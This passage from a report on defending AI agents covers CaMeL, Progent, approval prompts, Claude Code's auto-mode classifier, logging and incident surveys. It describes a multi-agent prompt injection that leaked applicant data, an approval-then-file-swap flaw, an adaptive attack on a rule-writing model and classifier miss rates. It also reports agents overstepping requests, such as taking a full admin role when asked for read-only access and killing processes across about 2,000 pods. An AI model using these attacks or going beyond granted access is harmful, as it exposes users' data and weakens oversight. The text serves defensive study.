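The most serious limitation is that some tasks can't be planned until the agent has read something. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a client's email requests, a model has to read the email before the agent can plan. Debugging is similar, because an error message may determine which file to open next. CaMeL can ask the user to approve an action that depends on untrusted data, but this brings back the interruptions agents are meant to avoid. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, since no one has a principled account of which of these tasks an organisation can secure.

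### Several protected agents and faulty gates

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a request to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. To fulfil it, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for the applicants' details, summarises them and passes the summary to a notification agent. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

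As CaMeL intends, the first two agents' planning models did not see the instruction. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model then read the malicious instruction and added an email to its plan. The applicants' details went to the attacker even though all three agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

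The researchers' solution sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the receiving agent's planning model can't see the data. On their version of AgentDojo, this reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. On the professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

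Ordinary programming mistakes can undermine deterministic controls too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a policy gate between an agent and the operating system and tested it on 313 cases. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's actions ran directly and 7.7% of the time with the full system. The full system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Much of the protection came from a sandbox, without which the same system let through 30.8% of attacks.

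Testing also uncovered four faults that Jing had missed when reviewing the design. In one early version, an attacker could get a file approved, then replace its contents, and the system would run the replacement. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval. These results come from one independent researcher's own system, but they show why a deterministic rule still needs testing.

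### An adaptive attack on Progent

Developers of these designs have mostly tested them against fixed lists of attacks. Filters had also looked strong in such tests, until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each filter. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools that rely on deterministic controls.

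Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They took eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo, paired each task with every injection in that part, and ran the whole study three times. Progent enforces its rules in software, but a language model can write the rules and loosen them as the task develops. The attack targeted this component, the only one that relies on a model's judgement. They described the malicious action as a routine step that had already been authorised, hoping the model would permit it.

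| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success: office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was probably weak. On average it did worse than the standard attack it was meant to improve on. Narisetty and colleagues chose milder wording to persuade the model writing the rules, and they suspect this also made the agent less likely to obey. The office tasks did not test Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence.

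The researchers also did not try an attack that uses only tools the rules already permit, which would not require loosening the rules. They describe their result as consistent with deterministic controls being harder to defeat than filters, but not as proof. Progent's developers had reported similar attack success rates, of about 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o. Both studies involved far less effort than Nasr and colleagues put into attacking filters.

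The drawbacks were easier to see. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop might be smaller with a stronger model, since the same model also wrote the rules.

### Perplexity's case for a last layer

In its reply to NIST, Perplexity, whose agents have millions of users, recommended a simpler kind of protection, arguing that every agent needs at least one layer of deterministic controls (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). These could restrict which tools the agent can call, limit how many payments or deletions it can make in a given time, or check that the values it passes to a tool have the right form.

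Their argument starts with the weaknesses of the other layers. Filters raise many false alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless documents. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. The organisation can discard everything the filter flags and lose many useful documents, or have people spend their time checking false alarms.

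Training has a different weakness, since a model can still ignore the ranking of instructions it has learned. CaMeL doesn't rely on the model to follow a ranking, but someone has to define in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate. Li and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for agents that accept any request.

A payment limit works the same way whether the agent is responding to an injection, a mistake or a misunderstood request, and an engineer can read the code to see what it allows. Li and colleagues describe human confirmation and lists of permitted tools as the most mature protections, already in wide use.

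These simple rules still allow many harmful actions. A daily limit of ten payments, for example, permits ten fraudulent ones. More detailed rules would block more attacks, but Li and colleagues warn that they are hard to write, check and maintain. As a direction for research, they suggest starting with the roles that companies already use to manage employees' access and adding a limit on the total risk an agent may take.

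### Which products include these designs

In May 2026, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. His examples included Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Gemini CLI. He advised organisations to use sandboxes, separate credentials and network limits instead of waiting for that to change.

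That month, Microsoft released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build their own agents. Microsoft labels FIDES experimental, and developers have to enable it and label their data sources. Enabling FIDES also turns on the dual LLM pattern by default.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add information-flow control to Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Users have to switch on this experimental feature too, and it covers only some of the tools on GitHub's MCP server. If a customer enables labelling in the settings, the server can label what it returns, for example marking issues in public repositories as untrusted. Copilot CLI keeps one combined label for everything the agent has read, as FIDES does. This doesn't contradict McKerchar's claim, because it is neither CaMeL nor the dual LLM pattern, but it does bring a related design to a finished coding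 agent.

Google has adopted another related design. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's platform for business agents now checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules. In the original research design, a model writes a policy using only trusted information, and ordinary software enforces it. Checking an action against such rules usually requires a model's judgement, so Google's version may not offer the same certainty.

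Companies can also write simpler rules for products they already use. GitHub (2026) included hooks for enforcing policy when it made Copilot CLI generally available in February. A company could use a hook to block certain tool calls, much as Progent does, but it would have to write and maintain the rules itself.

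## What do human approval and monitoring add?

Several of these designs rely on a person to approve some actions. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a travel assistant may pay for a flight if the user confirms the payment, and CaMeL can ask the user to approve an action that depends on untrusted data. The protection then depends on the user rejecting harmful actions. Organisations also monitor agents by recording what they do and checking the records for problems, so that someone can step in when an approval was wrong or nobody asked for one.

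### Approving every action, a plan or only risky steps

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions while the agent worked. In the strictest version, the agent asks before every action that could change something. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work. An "always allow" button reduces the interruptions, but each click expands the agent's permissions, and the researchers found no product with a principled way to reduce them again.

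Users can also approve a plan before the agent acts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read the code and ask questions, but it can't change a file until the user has accepted a written plan. The user judges the whole approach once instead of judging each command. Anthropic acknowledges that this approach depends on plans being short enough to read, and it still regards approval of individual actions as an important control. A plan can't show what the agent will come across later, such as a malicious instruction in a file it hasn't opened yet.

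A harness can also request approval only for risky actions, such as those that are hard to undo, but it needs a way to identify them. MCP lets a tool's description mark an action as destructive, but a deletion that is trivial in a test database may be disastrous in a live one. *Hedwig* (2026), a research design for coding agents, adjusts how often it requests approval to the user. Someone who approves nearly everything sees fewer checks on low-risk plans, but a plan that touches security-sensitive files always requires a person's approval. Software that learns from past approvals may, however, treat careless clicking as a considered preference.

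An agent may also stop and ask unprompted. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. These questions come when the model is unsure, so they do little to prevent mistakes it makes confidently.

### What a reviewer needs to see

OpenAI advises organisations to show reviewers an action's effect, the resource it affects and its destination, as well as the name of the service. If the hijacked email agent asks only for permission to use the mailbox, the user will probably agree, because the task requires it. A prompt showing that the agent is about to send private messages to an unfamiliar address gives the user a reason to refuse.

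The effect of a command is harder to show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command whose effect depends on a file in the project. It deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

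A system called Caper first runs each command in a sandbox with the network disconnected. It then gives a second model a short report on which files changed, which credentials the command read and where it tried to connect. If the second model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites the user's files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the reviewing model saw the conversation but not the effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When it also saw the effects, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the harmless tasks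 were still blocked.

The reviewers in this test were models, but a person who sees only the command lacks the same information. The model typically took about three seconds to decide on a command, and the sandbox added about half a second to each one it approved. The sandbox can't preview an action that has to reach outside it to work, such as a payment. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the sandbox or delays its damage, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

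### How people use approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

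Anthropic concludes that oversight changes form as users gain experience, from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about a dangerous action, although some corrections may have prevented one.

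The researchers also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. The real figures may be lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though they may reject one because they prefer another approach.

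Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

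The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces manual approval. But the decline within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, which were the same for early and late prompts.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

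### The case for fewer checks

The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". An organisation may then give an agent more access than it otherwise would, because it believes someone is checking. Oversight becomes harder when several agents work in parallel, since nobody can review every output.

Anthropic argues that governments should not require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company benefits from this position because customers value agents more when they interrupt less. Its usage data gives some support for fewer checks. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would rarely interrupt people. But nearly half the calls came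 from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse.

Wang, Li and Tian accept that current approval prompts work badly but argue that people can't be left out. An instruction such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify what the agent may touch, and a better model can't supply information the user never gave. They also point out that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate a model that checks it.

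These positions are compatible if the remaining checks depend on something only the user knows. In the invoice example, the finance manager knows whether the company wants to renew its document-signing contract. She is much less likely to notice if one of the dozens of shell commands she reviews in an afternoon sends a file to the wrong server.

### Automatic approval by a second model

Wang and colleagues reported that no product in their April review used a model to check an agent's actions against the user's intent. Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar check, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

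Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without review. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from misleading the classifier and keeps out most injected text.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 routine actions by its employees, this second step reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user.

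The share of dangerous actions it misses varies widely between tests. The independent test in the table, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, used ambiguous requests to manage computer systems.

| Test of auto mode | Cases | Dangerous cases not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | Not given | 7% |
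| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic: real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Wu and colleagues: harm hidden inside a tool | 102 | 62.7% |
| Machine Heart: ambiguous requests | 128 | 81% |

Auto mode works best when the danger is visible in the command. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among real actions, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

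The two highest figures come from tests designed to find weaknesses. In the ambiguous scenarios, many risky changes were made through file edits, which the classifier doesn't review. Wu and colleagues hid the harm where the classifier couldn't see it. They also used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so their figure isn't the error rate of Anthropic's product.

Auto mode outperformed the paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledges that auto mode may be less safe than carefully checking every action.

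Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two using 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. Auto-review made a much larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which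 had an attack success rate of 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Automatic approval is still probabilistic, so it can be wrong. OpenAI advises never relying on a model's review alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

### Connecting a person, an agent and an effect

After an agent has acted, an investigator needs to know who asked for the work, which agent did it and what changed. OpenAI lists the minimum records for this. Applied to the invoice agent that renewed a contract without authority, they might look like this:

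| Record | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Person and task | The finance manager asked for payment of this week's approved invoices |
| Agent | The running copy of the invoice agent that made the payment |
| Context and policy | A notice that the subscription was about to lapse, and the payment rules in force |
| Action and destination | A payment to the document-signing company |
| Approval or enforcement decision | The payment system allowed it because the vendor and amount were within the limits |
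| Result and effect | The payment succeeded and renewed the contract |

Without the last row, an investigator couldn't distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed one. Without the first, the payment would look routine.

No single system holds all of this. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record what the agent tried to do and with what authority. Security software on the machine records the state of the agent and its environment at the time. The harness can often show why the agent acted and which credentials it used. The organisation therefore needs a shared identifier, such as a task number, to match records across these systems.

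Model providers can't do this matching for their customers. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it may see each tool call without the ones before it. An organisation that builds its own agent has to keep the full history itself.

### Detecting unusual behaviour

Security teams traditionally look for signs of a break-in, such as a stolen password or strange network traffic. Anthropic notes that all seven example incidents in NIST's response guidance begin with "an attacker". The invoice agent had valid credentials, so its payment would not trigger the usual alerts.

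Some bad behaviour is easy to detect because of its scale. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) during a long session. A simple limit on how many processes an agent can stop at once could have caught this. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A single request for a role isn't unusual, so software has to compare it with the task to detect the problem. Auto mode blocked both actions, but the second required the classifier to judge what the employee wanted, and it sometimes gets such judgements wrong.

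Monitoring also has to cover work that one agent passes to another. In auto mode, the classifier checks a task when an agent delegates it, because the receiving agent will treat it as an instruction from the user. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, in case it was hijacked by something it read. If the history looks suspicious, the harness adds a warning to the results but still passes them on.

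All this recording creates a privacy risk, because prompts and tool results may include customers' details, private messages and passwords. A complete log therefore gives attackers another valuable target, and sending it to a model for analysis creates one more place where the data could leak. OpenAI recommends keeping the decisions and identifiers needed to review an action, while removing or protecting the content. Caper's reports, for instance, include the type of credential a command exposed but never its value.

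Logging less content also makes mistakes harder to explain. If the log records that the agent paid a vendor but not the notice that prompted the payment, an investigator may never learn whether the agent misread a real notice or obeyed a forged one. Anthropic had a similar problem in its own research, where privacy rules prevented staff from checking Claude's classifications against the underlying conversations. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open research problem.

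### Stopping the agent, revoking access and recovering

Suppose a support agent starts sending customer records to an outside address. A responder stops the agent, but the agent has already triggered an export of more records through another service. That service has its own valid token, so the export continues.

If the responder instead cancels the agent's credentials for the customer database, the agent can't fetch any more records. But it is still running, and it can send the records it has already read through any channel that doesn't need those credentials. The responder therefore has to stop the agent, revoke its access, and check that any work it delegated has also stopped.

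None of this retrieves records that have already leaked. The organisation can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but it can't make a leaked medical history private again. Wu and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent its file changes after each command so that it can reverse them. On a benchmark of 682 coding tasks, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approval. The researchers attribute this to credentials that had already left the machine.

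An agent might not undo its changes even when they are reversible. Across the 102 tasks with harmful tools, there were 36 runs in which the agent using YoloFS never undid its changes, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. An organisation needs backups and a recovery process that don't depend on the agent's own judgement.

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Responders stop the work and disable the narrowest capability that caused the problem, so unrelated agents can keep running. They then repair what changed and use the incident to improve the rules or tests. They should judge severity by what the agent completed, what is still active and whether other agents have the same weakness. A blocked attempt to export a million records is less severe than a successful export of a thousand, although both need investigation.

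Other agents can help reconstruct events, but OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow actions that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous cases to human responders. It also recommends a written plan for each live agent that sets out who responds, how to stop the work and what must happen before it resumes. Before giving agents broad autonomy, teams should rehearse their response to a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

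## Which defences have become standard?

A defence can be standard in three senses: experts widely recommend it, common products include it, or organisations report using it. Many organisations may not follow the advice in security guides or switch on the security features in their products, so a defence can be widely recommended or widely available without being widely used.

### What the responses to NIST recommend

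NIST received over 80 substantive responses to its January 2026 request for information and reported on them in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present new security threats, that concern about these threats is a barrier to adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

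*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the same responses by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, covers particular defences in more detail. Respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation such as sandboxing, and controls that operate while the agent runs. They also frequently asked for agents to have their own identities and narrow credentials, for monitoring that makes it possible to undo an agent's actions, and for human oversight that increases with the stakes.

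Filters received less support. Several respondents, including Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security company CrowdStrike, argued that defences inside the model are not enough and that every agent needs at least one deterministic layer outside it. Some cited adaptive attacks that had beaten published defences more than 90% of the time. These arguments still allow for filters as an extra layer. The institute's list of the most common requests includes nothing as specific as CaMeL, which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text.

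Respondents considered monitoring essential but immature. The security software company Splunk, the non-profit Partnership on AI and Georgetown University's research centre CSET all said that standards for logging are underdeveloped. Google asked for benchmarks designed to test agents. Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, unlike today's.

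Many of these recommendations match what the respondent sells. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Cognition recommends virtual machines, on which it built its product. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposes an operations centre that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. The agreement on least privilege is more convincing because it includes companies such as Autodesk, which makes design software. The institute does not count how many respondents recommended each defence, so "most recommended" could mean most of the 80 or a large minority.

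Another briefing puts more emphasis on adversarial testing, in which people or programs attack an organisation's own agents to find weaknesses. The AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for agents, published it with contributions from more than 40 security executives. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, the briefing recommends continuous testing as part of running agents. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, would reserve continuous testing for agents with access to sensitive data or live systems and check the others periodically.

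### What common products include

It is hard to tell which defences products include, because developers disclose little about them. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of deployed agents, *The AI Agent Index*, from published information and correspondence with developers. They found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety and risk management. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used products and has separate categories for autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. Neither index comes from a company that sells agent security, but readers can't always tell from them whether a product lacks a defence or its developer hasn't described it.

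The products with detailed documentation differ in which defences they turn on by default. Codex's sandbox is on and Claude Code's is off, although Claude Code reviews risky actions by default. Most agent products ask for approval while they work. MCP's authorisation is optional, and so is Microsoft's experimental information-flow control, which is the closest any mainstream toolkit comes to separation by design.

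Organisations mostly use the security controls that come with their platform, so the defaults matter. In June 2026, the news outlet VentureBeat surveyed 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. *The agent security gap* reports that 82% named controls from a model developer or cloud provider as their main layer of agent security. Products from specialist security companies each had a low single-digit share. If a provider leaves a control out or switches it off, few customers appear to be buying a replacement.

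Wang of 1Password argues that platforms should include sandboxed tools, short-lived credentials, enforced policies and full audit logs that work without custom engineering. Small companies would benefit most. In its response to NIST, a trade association for app developers warned against guidance that assumes every developer has the resources of a large cloud provider.

### What organisations report using

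Most figures on how widely defences are used come from surveys by companies that sell security products. The surveys also rely on respondents knowing which agents their organisations have, and many don't. The Cloud Security Alliance, a cloud and AI security non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 on behalf of Token Security. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 68% of respondents were confident that they could monitor their agents, but 82% of organisations had discovered agents they didn't know about, and 41% had discovered them several times. An organisation may therefore truthfully report that it restricts its agents while agents it doesn't know about run without restrictions.

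**Sandboxing.** In VentureBeat's June survey, 30% of organisations isolated their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. The share was 20% among companies with more than 1,000 employees and 35% among the rest, although the larger group had only about 36 companies. Another VentureBeat article, *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*, puts isolation at 18%. Both figures may undercount sandboxing, because a manager answering for a whole company might not include the sandbox that Codex turns on automatically on a developer's laptop.

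**Least privilege.** In the June survey, 49% of organisations enforced narrow permissions while agents ran, and the separate article gives 65%. But agents often have more access than they need. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies. The survey found that 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and that at about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them. One respondent described an agent that took data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, which caused errors in reports that took a while to trace.

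The separate VentureBeat article also reports that 8% of organisations both enforce permissions and isolate high-risk agents. This implies that about 44% of those that isolate agents also enforce permissions, compared with about 70% of those that don't. One would expect the opposite, since an organisation careful enough to do one would probably do the other. Some respondents may have treated the answers as alternatives and picked only the one that described them best, in which case the 8% figure is too low.

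**Agent identity.** In the June survey, 32% of organisations reported giving every agent its own identity with limited access. But respondents could choose more than one answer, and 69% reported shared credentials somewhere among their agents. When VentureBeat compared incident rates, it counted only 22 organisations (21%) as giving every agent its own identity. The 21% figure is probably closer to the truth, because at least some of the other organisations in the 32% had also reported shared credentials.

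Other surveys found similar results. Security Point Break (2026) reported that more than half of organisations used workload identities for agents, but 43% still relied on shared or generic accounts and 31% said agents sometimes acted under a person's identity. These figures overlap because one organisation can do all three. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that four in ten companies had not worked out how agents should log in to their APIs.

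**Filters and adversarial testing.** The clearest figures, which are also among the oldest, come from NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). NeuralTrust, which sells agent security, surveyed 164 security and data leaders in August and September 2025 and found that 27% had filters for prompt injection and 19% carried out red teaming, a form of adversarial testing. Use of filters has probably risen since then, because platforms now include them. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of organisations used OpenAI's guardrails, but that term can cover more than filters.

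The figure for OpenAI's guardrails was 26% in VentureBeat's previous survey, in April and May. Use is unlikely to have doubled within weeks. VentureBeat changed the wording of the question for June, and the new version counted every product a respondent had in place.

**Logging.** In the June survey, 47% of organisations monitored what their agents did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% could audit every agent action. In the AIUC-1 briefing, which uses a stricter measure, only 21% of executives reported complete visibility of their agents' permissions, tool use and data access.

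**Human approval.** The survey for Token Security found that 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but required a person to review higher-risk actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% gave agents full autonomy. Zorz's finding that 70% let agents act without human sign-off may include organisations that review only higher-risk actions. Together with those that gave agents full autonomy, they make up 66% of the Token Security sample, which is close to Zorz's figure.

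### The three tests applied

The table brings the three tests together. The percentages come from different samples and questions, so they show roughly how common each defence is but can't rank defences a few points apart.

| Defence | Widely recommended? | In common products? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Yes | Yes, in leading coding agents, but not always on by default | 18% to 30% isolate high-risk agents (VentureBeat) |
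| Least privilege | Yes | Partly, since some tools offer only broad permissions | 49% to 65% enforce permissions (VentureBeat) |
| Agent identity | Yes | Partly, since the general standards are mature but agent-specific ones are new | 21% to 32% for every agent (VentureBeat) |
| Filters | As an extra layer | Yes, and on by default in some | 27% in 2025 (NeuralTrust); current use unknown |
| Separation by design | Unknown | Experimental and optional | Unknown |
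| Human approval | Yes, for consequential actions | Yes | 77% for at least higher-risk actions (The Paypers) |
| Logging | Yes, though standards are immature | Yes, but records are often split between systems | 47% monitor agents (VentureBeat); 49% can audit every action (Zorz) |
| Adversarial testing | Yes | Developers test their own models; tools for testing a customer's set-up unknown | 19% in 2025 (NeuralTrust) |

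Human approval is the only defence that clearly passes all three tests. It is also one of the least dependable for routine commands, since most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse a dangerous command. It is popular because an approval prompt needs no new infrastructure, and a company can add one without deciding in advance what an agent may do.

Least privilege comes next, with the strongest support from experts and about half or more of organisations claiming to enforce it. But "enforce scoped permissions" could describe anything from a fresh credential for each task to a role an administrator set up once and never reviewed. The surveys do not distinguish between these, and OpenAI's invoice example shows how much the difference matters.

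Sandboxing has the widest gap between advice and use. Respondents to NIST put it among the most important defences, and the technology is mature, but fewer than a third of organisations report isolating even their riskiest agents. This may be partly because sandboxes suit coding agents, which run programs on a particular machine, better than agents that work through a company's online services. An agent that only calls a customer database and a mail service may have little on its own machine to confine, so its permissions in those services matter more.

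### Why reported incident rates range from 18% to 88%

The same surveys are the usual source for claims about how often agents cause security incidents. Their results differ mainly because they count different things.

| Survey | Who paid for it | Sample | What counted as an incident | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, published 15 April 2026 | Zenity, which sells agent security | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year; no definition in the public summary | 47% |
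| Cloud Security Alliance, published 21 April 2026 | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An agent-related incident in the past year; no definition in the announcement | 65% |
| Gravitee, December 2025 | Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents | 750 technology executives and practitioners | An incident "experienced or suspected" in the past 12 months | 88% |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | VentureBeat, with no outside sponsor named | 107 organisations | A confirmed incident, or a near-miss caught before harm | 54% |
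| NeuralTrust, August to September 2025 | NeuralTrust | 164 security and data leaders | Whatever the respondent considered a "security incident related to AI agents" | 19.5% |

VentureBeat's 54% consists of 18% with a confirmed incident and 36% with only a near-miss. The confirmed share is close to NeuralTrust's figure, even though the surveys were nine months apart. Near-misses can range from an agent almost publishing customer records to a permission rule correctly blocking a bad request.

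Gravitee's question was the broadest. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), it asked whether the organisation had "experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident", so a respondent who had only wondered whether an agent had read the wrong file could answer yes. Gravitee (2026) kept the words "experienced or suspected" in announcing the results. But by March, in *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), Gravitee was describing suspected incidents as breaches, with over 80% of firms in every major industry "reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks".

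Other figures from the Gravitee survey are also uncertain. Gravitee and CSO Online report a sample of 750, while OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* attributes the same 88% to a Gravitee survey of 919 people. Gravitee says 47% of agents are not actively monitored or secured, but CSO Online says 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one account may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

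Gravitee extrapolated from a survey to claim that large US and UK firms run three million agents. It multiplied the survey's average of 36.9 agents per firm by about 85,000, the estimated number of firms with at least 250 employees. A few respondents with very many agents could raise that average a great deal, and firms that answer a survey about agents may have more of them than other firms.

Two Cloud Security Alliance surveys of the same profession, published six days apart, found very different incident rates. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 47% of organisations had an incident, while the later survey, for Token Security, put the figure at 65% (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so the 18-point gap must have another cause, such as who responded or how the question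 was worded. The Token Security announcement refers to "AI agent-related incidents", without the word "security", so its figure may include agents that simply disrupted operations.

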